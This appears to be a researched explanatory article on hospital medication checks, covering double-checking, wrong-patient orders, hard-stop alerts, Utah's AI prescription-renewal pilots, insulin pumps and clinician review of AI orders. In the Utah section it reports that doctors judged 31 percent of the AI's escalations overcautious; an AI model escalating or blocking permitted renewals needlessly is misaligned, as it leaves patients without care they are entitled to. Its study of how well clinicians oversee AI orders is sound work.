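When a hospital requires a second nurse to check a high-risk drug, she is supposed to work separately. But if her colleague holds up a syringe and says "5 mg of morphine for bed four, can you check it?", she knows what to expect before she looks, which researchers call a primed check.

Westbrook, Li and Raban (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, measured how common priming is. Observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. The hospital required a double check for 3,563 of those doses, and the nurses almost always complied. But 3,296 of the required checks were primed, and only 36, or 1 percent, were independent.

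A reviewer compared the doses with the patients' records without knowing which doses the nurses had double-checked. Where the hospital required a double check, errors were about as likely with a double check as without one (odds ratio 0.89, confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21). Each check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

Primed checks may still be useful. Nurses skipped or failed to complete the check for only 231 doses, so the comparison group was small, and the confidence interval includes a useful benefit. The study also had only 36 independent checks, too few to show whether independence would have helped.

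Nurses also chose to double-check 416 of the 1,577 doses for which the hospital did not require it, and errors were less likely in the double-checked doses (odds ratio 0.71). Perhaps a nurse who asks for a check because she is unsure tells her colleague what worries her, and both look more carefully. But nurses may also ask for a second check mainly when the ward is quiet, which could itself reduce errors.

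Simulations show that a double check can miss detectable errors. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* reports 29 errors in ordering or preparing a drug that nurses could have caught when they double-checked it. All 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the nurses checked the step that was wrong but did not recognise the mistake. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, another simulation, staff performed a median of one of the seven double-check items, and fewer than half checked the dose.

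### How much a second check adds

An error gets past two checks only if both people miss it:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

Suppose two nurses each miss 10 percent of errors. If their misses are unrelated, then out of 1,000 errors, 100 get past the first nurse and 10 of those, or 1 percent of the total, get past the second. But if the second nurse misses 60 percent of the errors that the first one missed, 60 get through, or 6 percent of the total. She then catches 40 percent of the remaining errors instead of 90 percent.

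A hospital could easily overlook this, because the second nurse might still catch 90 percent of errors. Out of 1,000 errors, she would miss 60 of the 100 her colleague missed, but only 40 of the 900 her colleague caught. If tested separately, the two nurses would look equally reliable. To find out whether they miss the same errors, the hospital would have to test both on the same set and compare the results.

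The 60 percent is illustrative, but some kinds of error could push it higher. A 2020 systematic review by Koyama and colleagues distinguishes errors that arise within one person, such as a slip of attention, from errors with an outside cause, such as illegible handwriting. A second nurse is unlikely to repeat a colleague's slip but may well misread the same handwriting, especially if the colleague has just read it aloud.

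### Does independence help in practice?

Koyama and colleagues found 13 studies of double-checking, only three of which were good quality, and concluded that there was not enough evidence that it reduces errors. None of the studies measured harm to patients, and only three reported whether the checks were independent or primed.

The largest trial in the review, by Kruse and colleagues, covered 129,234 doses on three wards for older patients in Australia. The error rate was 2.98 per 1,000 doses with one nurse and 2.12 with two, a difference of about one error per 1,160 doses. If each check took 6.4 minutes, as in the children's hospital, nurses would spend about 124 hours to prevent one error. The true figure is probably lower, because the trial relied partly on voluntary incident reports and must have missed some errors.

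In a trial of insulin injections, double-checking appeared to reduce errors, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for the same nurse giving many doses. They also counted errors differently in the two groups, using anonymous self-reports where nurses double-checked and patients' charts where they did not. Nurses may not report every error, so even the apparent benefit is doubtful.

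The best evidence that independence matters is indirect, because it comes from comparing studies at two hospitals. In a Finnish hospital, observers found that nurses double-checked 81 percent of 1,058 doses, and the odds of an error were 56 percent lower in those doses. The Finnish researchers described these checks as independent. Nearly all the checks in the children's hospital were primed, and they showed no clear benefit. But the Finnish patients were adults rather than children, and neither study assigned the checks at random.

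In a small randomised simulation by Douglass and colleagues, 43 pairs of nurses treated a simulated patient. Some pairs gave insulin, which required a double check, and others gave midazolam, which did not. The researchers planted two errors. Every pair in the double-check group caught the wrong drug, compared with 54 percent of the single-check group. For the wrong dose, the figures were 33 and 9 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Nurses may also be more careful with insulin than with midazolam, whatever the rules are. Within the double-check group, nurses caught both errors more often when the check was independent than when it was primed.

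The two planted errors also called for different skills. Pfeiffer (2020) points out that the dose errors were in the prescription itself and depended on the patient's weight, so nurses could not find them just by comparing the drug with the order. Pfeiffer argues that the critical thinking needed to find such errors should be kept separate from checking.

ISMP's *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* accepts that good studies are scarce but defends the judicious use of independent checks. At the time, that position rested largely on reasoning. *Is independent double-checking superior to single-checking in medication administration error detection* (2026), a randomised simulation trial, started from the premise that no empirical evidence showed that independent double-checking catches more errors than one nurse working alone.

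Hospitals would probably do better with a few independent checks than with thousands of primed ones, in which the first nurse tells the second what to expect. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, recommend requiring double-checks only in higher-risk situations and defining exactly what makes a check independent. The 14 studies they reviewed suggest that a blanket rule fails because nurses are interrupted, can't find a free colleague, or have to work in crowded medication rooms.

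### Typing in the patient's initials

A doctor with many patients can easily place an order in the wrong chart. In *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013) looked for these mistakes by using software to find orders that a doctor cancelled and then placed for a different patient. Both steps had to happen within ten minutes, according to Columbia University's *Our Impact*. The researchers phoned the people who had placed such orders and confirmed that 170 of 223 were real mistakes.

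By this measure, staff at four hospitals placed 5,246 orders for the wrong patient in 2009, or 58 per 100,000 orders. Voluntary reports had suggested that an average hospital had nine such orders a year.

Adelman and colleagues then ran a randomised trial with 4,028 doctors and other staff who place orders, covering 901,776 ordering sessions. One group saw an alert with the patient's name, gender and age, and had to click once to continue. Another had to type the patient's initials, gender and age before they could open the order screen. The control group had no extra step. The click reduced the odds of a wrong-patient order by 16 percent, and typing reduced them by about 40 percent.

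Typing might work better because it checks the chart against the doctor's memory of the patient. Suppose a doctor wants to order a drug for Maria Lopez, aged 54, but has opened another patient's chart. If the alert shows the other patient's name, she can click through it without reading, because she expects it to be right. If she has to type the patient's initials and age, she enters Maria's, and they don't match the chart.

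That explanation is plausible, but the trial did not test it directly. Typing also took longer, 6.6 seconds according to *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016), and a pause of that length might have helped even without the typing. About 60 percent of the errors remained. The trial also counted only mistakes that doctors noticed and corrected within minutes, so it does not show how many wrong orders reached patients.

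It is also unclear whether typing stays effective once it becomes a habit. The trial lasted about half a year. In the 2016 project, wrong-patient orders fell by 35 percent in an emergency department that used a similar step, but over only eight weeks.

Hospitals can also make it easier to notice that the wrong chart is open. Newborns often share a first name such as "Babygirl" in hospital records. When one intensive care unit switched to names based on the mother's first name, such as "Wendysgirl", the odds of a wrong-patient order fell by 36 percent, according to Columbia University. That is almost as large as the effect of typing. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* covers more than 2.5 million orders and reports fewer wrong-patient orders when the chart displayed a photograph. Neither study was randomised, but neither change takes doctors any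 extra time, so both are worth trying before adding another step.

### What a block can cost

One remedy for ignored warnings is to make them impossible to ignore. Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested this in a randomised trial with nearly 2,000 clinicians. The warning was about prescribing warfarin, a blood thinner, with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, the antibiotic sold as Septra, because the combination can cause bleeding.

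In the intervention group, the software blocked any order that would combine the two drugs. Strom's team called this a "nearly hard stop" because clinicians could get past it with some trouble. According to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, they could either record that the antibiotic was meant to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia or phone the pharmacy. In the control group, the hospitals followed their usual practice, in which a pharmacist phoned the person who had placed the order.

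The block changed far more orders. According to Penn Medicine, clinicians did not reorder the drug within ten minutes after 57.2 percent of alerts in the intervention group, compared with 13.5 percent in the control group. But after six months the university's ethics board stopped the trial because four patients had to wait for a drug they needed, though none came to harm. The board had originally objected to the trial because its members were so sure the block would work that they thought it unethical to withhold it from the control group.

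The four delays amount to about 2 percent of the 194 blocked orders in the analysis. Whether the block was worth those delays depends on how many bleeds it prevented, but the trial's main result was about orders, not bleeding. Another weakness is that if a clinician gave up on an order for a patient who needed the drug, this would have counted as the desired response.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a similar pattern on a much larger scale in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*. In 2024, software at an eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai flagged 123,914 prescriptions for breaking its rules and sorted them into three levels.

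| Level | What the doctor had to do | Prescriptions flagged | Stopped (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Nothing | 52,146 | 1.0 |
| Warning | Revise the prescription or write down a reason | 68,341 | 54.2 |
| Mandatory | Revise the prescription | 3,427 | 96.9 |

The levels covered different kinds of problems, so the block may not explain the whole difference. Flagged prescriptions were also not necessarily dangerous. When pharmacists revised the dosing rule for one children's nasal spray, the software flagged 3,022 prescriptions in May, up from two to four a month.

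The warning level was less strict in practice than on paper. If a doctor gave a reason and a pharmacist was online, the software sent the prescription to the pharmacist, but issued it anyway if the pharmacist did not answer within 30 seconds. A surgical team, by contrast, has to agree before the incision. Pharmacists had 1,384 prescriptions to review and ran out of time on 295 of them. Doctors could also insist after a pharmacist objected. They did so for 60 prescriptions, and 58 went ahead.

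### Why most alerts are false

A block is only as useful as the alerts that trigger it. The chance that an alert points to a real error depends on how many orders are wrong (p), what share of the wrong orders the software detects (d), and how often it flags an order that is right (f):

P(order is wrong, given an alert) = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Suppose 1 order in 1,000 is wrong, roughly in line with published rates for wrong-patient orders, and the software flags 90 percent of wrong orders and 5 percent of correct ones. Out of 100,000 orders, it flags 90 of the 100 wrong ones and 4,995 of the 99,900 correct ones. About 1 alert in 56 is real, so a doctor who dismissed every alert without reading it would be right 98 percent of the time.

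Reducing false alarms would raise the share of alerts that are real far more than catching more errors would. If the false alarm rate fell from 5 percent to 0.1 percent, the software would flag 100 correct orders along with the 90 wrong ones, and nearly half of the alerts would be real. If the software instead caught every wrong order but kept the 5 percent false alarm rate, only 1 alert in 51 would be real.

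By the same arithmetic, a hard stop with a 5 percent false alarm rate would hold up about 55 correct orders for every error it stopped. Hospitals should therefore reserve hard stops for narrowly defined orders that are almost never the right treatment, such as daily methotrexate for arthritis. Even the drug combination in Strom's trial was too broad by that standard, since about 300 patients a year at the university's hospitals received both drugs, some for good reason.

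### What override rates tell us

Clinicians dismiss most alerts about drug interactions. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) pooled studies of these alerts and found that 79.8 percent were overridden. An earlier meta-analysis, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), put the figure at 90 percent.

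The usual explanation is alert fatigue, in which people see so many pointless alerts that they stop paying attention. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how overriding can become automatic, so that clinicians also miss the alerts that matter. But a high override rate does not by itself show that this has happened, because overriding a pointless alert is correct.

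In *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* (Bauer, Busse and colleagues, 2025), pharmacists at a German university hospital reviewed 647 alerts, most of which the software had classed as severe. They judged 535 factually correct, but only 105, or 16 percent of the total, relevant to the patient. For example, the software warned that two drugs together can raise potassium to dangerous levels, although the patient's potassium was normal. None of the allergy alerts was relevant. The hospital had already customised the software to reduce such alerts.

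If doctors at that hospital had overridden every irrelevant alert and no others, their override rate would have been 84 percent, close to the averages in the meta-analyses. Doctors at a much worse hospital could have the same rate by dismissing alerts at random. To tell the two apart, someone has to judge each override. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that the share of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2 percent to over 90 percent, which may reflect differences in how researchers judged them as much as differences between hospitals.

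Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, found that only 1 of 22 systematic reviews gave a measurable definition of alert fatigue. They suggest looking for a large, lasting drop from an earlier baseline in how often clinicians respond appropriately to alerts. This would distinguish clinicians who have stopped paying attention from those who never had much reason to.

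The pharmacists in the German hospital also intervened 244 times to improve patients' treatment, 158 of them without being prompted by an alert. They attended ward rounds and could consider laboratory results and the patient's other drugs, so they discarded the software's false alarms and found problems it had missed. Doctors accepted 92 percent of their interventions. A colleague is harder to ignore than a pop-up window, but the pharmacists had probably also earned attention by raising only what mattered.

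*Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) combined eight studies with more than 43,000 patients. The alerts had a modest effect on what doctors prescribed but did not significantly reduce the harmful interactions they were meant to prevent. The confidence interval ran from 44 percent lower odds of a harmful interaction to 34 percent higher, so a worthwhile benefit is still possible.

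Hospitals may not notice when an alert does no good, just as they may not notice a useless time-out if they judge it by its ticked boxes. In interviews for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, staff said their organisation considered an alert successful if it fired as designed and gave accurate information, regardless of whether doctors accepted it or patients benefited. The hospital rarely changed or retired old alerts.

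### Conditions for a working check

The label after each condition is the strongest kind of support it has.

- The second person does not hear the first person's answer before checking. *Observation:* double-checking went with fewer errors in the Finnish hospital, where the checks were independent, and a small simulation points the same way.
- The check draws on something besides the order, such as the patient's weight or diagnosis. *Reasoning:* this is what the barcode scan lacked in the Septra overdose.
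- The person has to produce the answer, not just confirm it. *Trial:* typing in the patient's details prevented more wrong-patient orders than a click.
- A mismatch stops the act until someone resolves it. *Trial:* the nearly hard stop changed about four times as many orders as usual practice, although its effect on patients is unknown.
- There is a fast way past the block for a patient who needs the treatment. *Trial:* four patients had to wait for their drugs when the way past was too slow.
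- False alarms are rare enough that an alarm is worth reading. *Reasoning:* the arithmetic is clear, and high override rates are consistent with it, but no trial here varied the false alarm rate alone.
- The hospital measures how many errors the check catches, using seeded errors where that is safe. *Observation:* in the German surgical study, even complete time-outs often missed planted errors.

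## Which AI systems already order, dose or schedule care, and what is checked before they act?

AI systems already order, dose and schedule care, and the checks on them differ widely. In Utah, an AI system decides whether to renew prescriptions for about 190 drugs, and in mid-2026 a doctor still reviewed each renewal before it reached a pharmacy. Automated insulin pumps adjust doses every few minutes without anyone's approval, but only within set limits. AI phone agents book medical appointments, and little has been published on how often they get a booking wrong.

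### How Utah's AI renews a prescription

An AI system from the company Doctronic can renew existing prescriptions in Utah for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew controlled substances such as opioids. Utah's AI office can suspend some state rules so that a company can test a product, and it did so for Doctronic in October 2025. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which all the parties signed despite its title. Renewals began in December 2025, according to The Salt Lake Tribune (2026).

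Suppose a man has run out of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug. He proves his identity through an outside service and photographs his pill bottle, and the software checks that the name on the label is his. It then looks him up in Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacy dispensing records. If he has a newer prescription with a different dose, a doctor takes over. Otherwise the AI asks why he takes the drug and whether it is working, then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and blood tests. If his answers fit the clinical guidelines, the AI approves the renewal. The pharmacist can see that the renewal came from an AI, and either the pharmacist or the patient can ask for a doctor to review it.

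Much like a barcode scan, the first few steps confirm that this is the right patient and that the drug and dose match the last prescription. It is harder to check whether he should still be taking the drug, and for that the AI relies mostly on his own answers. He may not know if his blood pressure has become too low. A source quoted in Drug Topics (2026) noted that the AI can't measure it before renewing lisinopril, but a pharmacist can.

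### How many renewals does a doctor review?

Under the agreement, doctors review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they review every renewal after it has gone there. From then on, they review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month, along with any case the AI escalates.

Other accounts differ. Medical Economics (2026) reports that doctors review the first 250 renewals in each drug class, rather than the first 250 patients overall. The drug list has at least nine classes, so that rule would require at least 2,250 advance reviews before all the classes were released. For the second phase, Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check only 10 percent of cases.

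It is unclear whether any renewal has gone out without advance review. About seven months into the partnership, Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in its first phase. The AI had completed fewer than 600 requests by the end of September. That total could exceed the agreement's limit of 250 patients, but if the limit applies to each class separately, at most two classes could have reached it. Even then, the state requires consistent safety before the next phase can start.

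### Why agreement was both 91 and 97 percent

In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and escalated the other 28 percent to a doctor. Doctors thought 31 percent of those escalations were overcautious.

The two agreement figures describe the same renewals. Of every 100 that the AI recommended, the first doctor accepted 91. For the other nine, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. A second doctor reviewed those nine and accepted about six, so at least one doctor accepted 97.

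The second doctor apparently saw only the renewals that the first had questioned, so a second opinion could only raise the figure. If the second doctor had also reviewed the 91 accepted renewals and questioned 9 percent of them, about eight more would have been questioned, leaving 83 that both doctors accepted.

In *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, the State of Utah reports that doctors agreed with the AI as often as with each other, so some of their disagreement with the AI may be ordinary variation between doctors. But the reviewers worked for Doctronic and relied on the information the AI had gathered, so their approval is weak evidence that the AI asked everything it should have.

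Utah set a stricter standard for Legion Health, whose AI renews some psychiatric prescriptions. According to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*, Legion must exceed 98 percent agreement over its first 250 requests, which allows at most four disagreements. Neither of Doctronic's figures would meet that threshold. Doctronic's agreement lists the agreement rate as a benchmark but sets no minimum.

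### What happened to 2,317 requests

On 22 October 2026, the public radio station KUER published further figures obtained by the Utah Investigative Journalism Project. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) summarises them. Patients made 2,317 requests from January through September, and the AI completed fewer than 600. In 13 of the reviewed renewals, both doctors disagreed with the AI and there was a safety concern.

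Those 13 may be the 3 percent left over from the 97 percent figure, since 13 is 3 percent of about 430. The completion rate, about a quarter at most, is harder to reconcile with the 72 percent that the AI recommended for renewal. The 72 percent may exclude people who gave up, failed the identity check or asked for a drug not on the list.

None of this shows that the AI harmed anyone. About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents and rated the disagreements as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. But doctors were then reviewing every renewal before it went out. If 3 percent of renewals were questionable in the final phase, there would be 30 in every 1,000. A review of a 10 percent sample would find about three of them, and only after the prescriptions had gone to the pharmacy.

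### The case for letting an AI renew prescriptions

The strongest argument is that many patients have no easy alternative. About 22 percent of Utah adults have no primary care provider, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026). Patients can wait weeks for an appointment, while the AI can process an eligible request in minutes for $4.

The office cites an estimate that 125,000 US deaths a year are associated with not taking medicines as prescribed. Faster renewals could prevent only some of these, since people also stop taking drugs because of cost or side effects. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes about 30 percent of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription. When the state posted its three-month update, it did not yet have robust evidence that the pilot helps.

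The office also points out that ordinary renewals are often less careful than critics imply. Doctors covering for a colleague may approve a queue of requests without looking closely at recent tests. Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill of some drugs without the prescriber's approval. The office concedes that a pharmacist may know the patient, and that missing information matters most in chronic illness, which Doctronic's AI handles.

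The state can also watch what happens. Doctronic must send monthly reports, and the state can end the pilot at any time.

### The case against

In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension. It had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. The board argued that every refill requires a new clinical assessment, because patients may otherwise stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

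Utah officials refused to suspend the pilot, mainly because a doctor was reviewing every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). That is a good reason to continue the first phase, but it doesn't address the later phases, when the AI would act before a doctor reviewed the renewal. The American College of Physicians objected to letting the AI act first in a letter to the board, arguing that agreement rates alone do not show that the AI is safe to use independently.

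In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the board's chair, Alan Smith, gave the example of blood thinners, which can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. The old prescription would still match the pill bottle, and a patient who has not noticed any bleeding could answer every question honestly and still get a harmful renewal.

Jaiswal and colleagues made the general version of this argument in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in August 2026. Nonalgorithmic quotes them as writing, "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see". Public materials do not show that the system has access to laboratory results or doctors' notes. For example, a specialist might have stopped a drug last week while the dispensing record still shows an active prescription.

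The state's main reply is that it excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the agreement's list includes levothyroxine, a thyroid drug whose dose doctors adjust using blood tests. In its own memo, the office also proposed requiring recent blood tests for some blood thinners and for chlorthalidone, a diuretic. It proposed referring blood thinner requests to a doctor if there was any warning sign of bleeding, and removing flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, from the list.

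The office did not require access to the patient's full health record. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free video visit, and note the reason if they declined. This keeps the service open to people without a regular doctor, but their recent history may be the hardest to check.

### Psychiatric drugs and first prescriptions

Legion's AI has narrower limits. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, it can't renew antipsychotics or benzodiazepines, and it must hand the patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, mania, pregnancy or severe side effects. These hard stops work only if the patient discloses the problem or the AI recognises it.

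Utah expanded its health care AI programme in October 2026. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) lists prescription renewals, acne care and physical therapy after childbirth. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) names pilots by Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI. One of the new agreements lets an AI issue a patient's first acne prescription, and doctors must review every case, according to KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026).

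A first prescription is harder to check than a renewal because there is no earlier prescription to compare it with. The AI has to get the diagnosis right as well as the drug. A pharmacy scan can then confirm only that the patient is getting what the AI ordered.

### Insulin pumps that set their own doses

For years, people with type 1 diabetes have let software adjust their insulin. In automated insulin delivery, a sensor under the skin measures glucose about every five minutes and sends the reading to a pump. An algorithm predicts future glucose levels and increases or decreases the insulin accordingly. Most users still have to enter their meals.

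Tandem's Control-IQ insulin pump software predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead and stops background insulin if the predicted level is dangerously low. If the predicted level is high, it can give an extra dose, but at most once an hour and only 60 percent of the calculated correction. If the pump gets no sensor readings for 20 minutes, it returns to the patient's preset rate.

No one approves each automatic insulin dose. The system protects patients by keeping these doses small and measuring their effect soon afterwards, so it can hold back later insulin if it has given too much. A 90-day prescription renewal has no such feedback unless someone arranges it. This comparison is an inference, since no study has tested the two designs against each other.

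Control-IQ has much stronger trial evidence than AI renewals do. A six-month randomised trial, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2019, included 168 people with type 1 diabetes. Those using the system increased their time in the target glucose range from 61 to 71 percent, while the comparison group stayed at 59 percent. No one in either group had severe low blood sugar. One person using the system developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous result of too little insulin.

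Recalls show where the protection can fail. In 2025 Abbott warned that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors gave falsely low readings. A pump that relied on such a reading would withhold insulin the patient needed, just as a barcode scan approves a drug that matches a wrong order. In 2024 Tandem recalled a version of its phone app that could drain the pump's battery until the pump shut down and delivered no insulin, even at the preset rate.

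### Agents that book appointments

Scheduling agents answer a clinic's phone, ask what the caller needs and book a slot. Zocdoc, a US booking company, launched one called Zo in 2025. Such an agent can check the caller's identity, the clinic's booking rules and the calendar before it acts.

Companies tend to publicise how many calls their agents complete without staff, which is a poor measure of safety. If a caller with new chest pain asks for a routine check-up and the agent books one three weeks away, the call counts as a success, and the booking matches both the request and the calendar. Nobody may notice the mistake until the patient gets worse, and moving the appointment then doesn't undo the delay.

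To measure such errors, a clinic would have to review a sample of calls and judge whether each patient got the right kind of appointment soon enough. The sample should include calls that ended without a booking, because checking only booked appointments would miss patients who gave up.

### Tests in simulated health records

Researchers can test agents safely in simulated records. *MedAgentBench* (2025), from a team at Stanford, gave AI models 300 tasks involving 100 patient profiles, such as finding a test result or ordering a drug. The best model completed about 70 percent of them. It did better at looking up information than at tasks that changed the record, such as placing an order.

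Models have improved a great deal since then, so those scores are a poor guide to what current agents can do. More importantly, the instructions often specify the right action, such as ordering potassium if the last result was low. A high score would show that an agent can carry out a correct instruction, but not that it would notice when an instruction was wrong for the patient.

### What the law allows

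State and federal laws do not technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Utah waived its own requirements but cannot waive federal law, and its agreement with Doctronic leaves the company subject to federal law. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. Automated insulin systems, by contrast, go through FDA review before companies can sell them.

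The Healthy Technology Act, introduced in Congress in January 2025, would let an AI qualify as a prescriber if the state authorised it and the FDA had cleared or approved it. TechTarget reports that Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, has called for a licensing framework with common standards for deciding when an AI is ready to practise.

Responsibility for a harmful renewal is also unsettled. The Utah agreement preserves patients' right to sue, but Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. In its May memo, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals made under the pilot.

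## Can a clinician's approval serve as the final check on an AI's order?

A clinician reviewing an AI's orders will stop some of the wrong ones, but probably too few for approval to be the only final check. In one simulation, doctors missed two-thirds of the errors in AI-written messages to patients. Reviewers seem to do better when they can examine the evidence themselves, and worse when they have a long queue. Most of the experiments used diagnoses, messages or pictures of pills, so their results may not hold for live drug orders.

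### The case for approval

In this kind of check, an AI prepares an order, and a named clinician must read and accept it before it reaches the patient. *Large Language Models for Drug-Related Adverse Events in Oncology Pharmacy* describes a detailed version of this check for cancer drugs. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, searches the records for side effects and suggests a response, such as a lower dose. A pharmacist sees the suggestion with the passages that support it, then accepts, changes or dismisses it and records a short reason. In high-risk cases, such as a severe side effect, the pharmacist must confirm any change to an order before it is made.

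Requiring a clinician's approval has advantages. The clinician may know something the AI doesn't, for example that the patient seemed confused this morning. Her reasons for dismissing suggestions give the hospital a list of mistakes to fix. A person also remains responsible, which most of the trainee family doctors interviewed in Germany for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* took for granted. One said, "I just need to have seen it, but I make the decision." Three of the trainees also described cases in which an AI's answer could have strongly influenced them.

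Human review can remove errors. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking, cites a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6 to 7.8 percent after people reviewed notes made by speech recognition. But checking these notes is easier than approving an order, because the reviewer can compare the text with what someone said.

### What doctors do with wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny. A randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested for it in 2025. The 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual references. The researchers put errors into the recommendations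 that half the physicians saw for three of the cases.

The physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3 percent. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Those with error-free advice ranked the right diagnosis first in 90.5 percent of cases, compared with 76.1 percent for those with flawed advice. These averages appear to cover all six cases, so the gap was probably larger in the three cases where the advice contained errors.

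The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none, and part of the gap may reflect how much the correct advice helped the other physicians. On the other hand, the trial may understate the effect of flawed advice on someone approving an AI's order, who always sees the AI's answer. Only about 70 percent of the participants consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

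Experience offers some protection. In an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that very experienced readers rated 82.3 percent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 percent when it was wrong. Inexperienced readers fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent. The first ten suggestions were always right, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong, a far higher error rate than any hospital should accept from a real product.

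Some newer results are more reassuring. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial with pathologists in which the AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. By the study's strict definition, adopting a wrong prediction caused harm in only 12. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, found no sign that doctors copied the AI's assessments into their notes. This suggests that doctors keep thinking for themselves in at least some settings, though it doesn't show that they would have caught a wrong assessment.

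### Reviewing messages and pills

The closest experiment to having clinicians approve an AI's orders had them review its replies to patients. Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors, and let them edit each draft before "sending" it. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average, and only one doctor addressed all four. Still, 90 percent agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

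Clinicians don't accept everything an AI writes. At a New York health system, 75 professionals used only 19.4 percent of AI-drafted replies to patients, according to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025). But a draft is easy to ignore when the clinician can write two sentences instead, or not reply at all. Rejecting an order is harder because it usually means working out what the patient should get instead.

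Pharmacists did much better in a task where they could see the evidence. In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (2025), Lester, Rowell and colleagues asked 30 pharmacists to compare a photograph of the pills in a bottle with a picture of the right drug. Without AI, the pharmacists rejected 81.2 percent of the wrong drugs. When an AI correctly advised rejection, they rejected more than 90 percent. When it wrongly approved the drug, they rejected 76.7 percent if they saw only its recommendation and 83.3 percent if they also saw how certain it was.

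Wrong approvals hardly affected these pharmacists, perhaps because they could still see the pills alongside the AI's answer. But each pharmacist saw only two wrong approvals, so the two rejection rates come from just 23 and 25 rejections out of 30. The researchers had also deliberately lowered the AI's accuracy from about 98 percent to 79 percent. Pharmacists using a more accurate system would see fewer errors and might check less carefully.

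Clinicians with the power to reject an AI's orders will also sometimes reject good ones. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised study of 101 US doctors in which access to AI improved the doctors' treatment plans. But the doctors often left out valuable suggestions the AI had made, and they still scored below many AI systems working alone.

### The reviewer already knows the answer

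Approval resembles the primed double checks in the children's hospital, where the second nurse heard the dose before she looked at the syringe. The clinician sees the AI's proposed order first, and often she sees only the AI's summary of the chart. Suppose a patient's kidneys are failing, so the usual dose of a drug is now too high. If the AI orders that dose and its summary omits the latest kidney test, the order will look reasonable. To catch the error, the clinician would have to open the chart and look for the test result, though nothing on the screen suggests she needs it.

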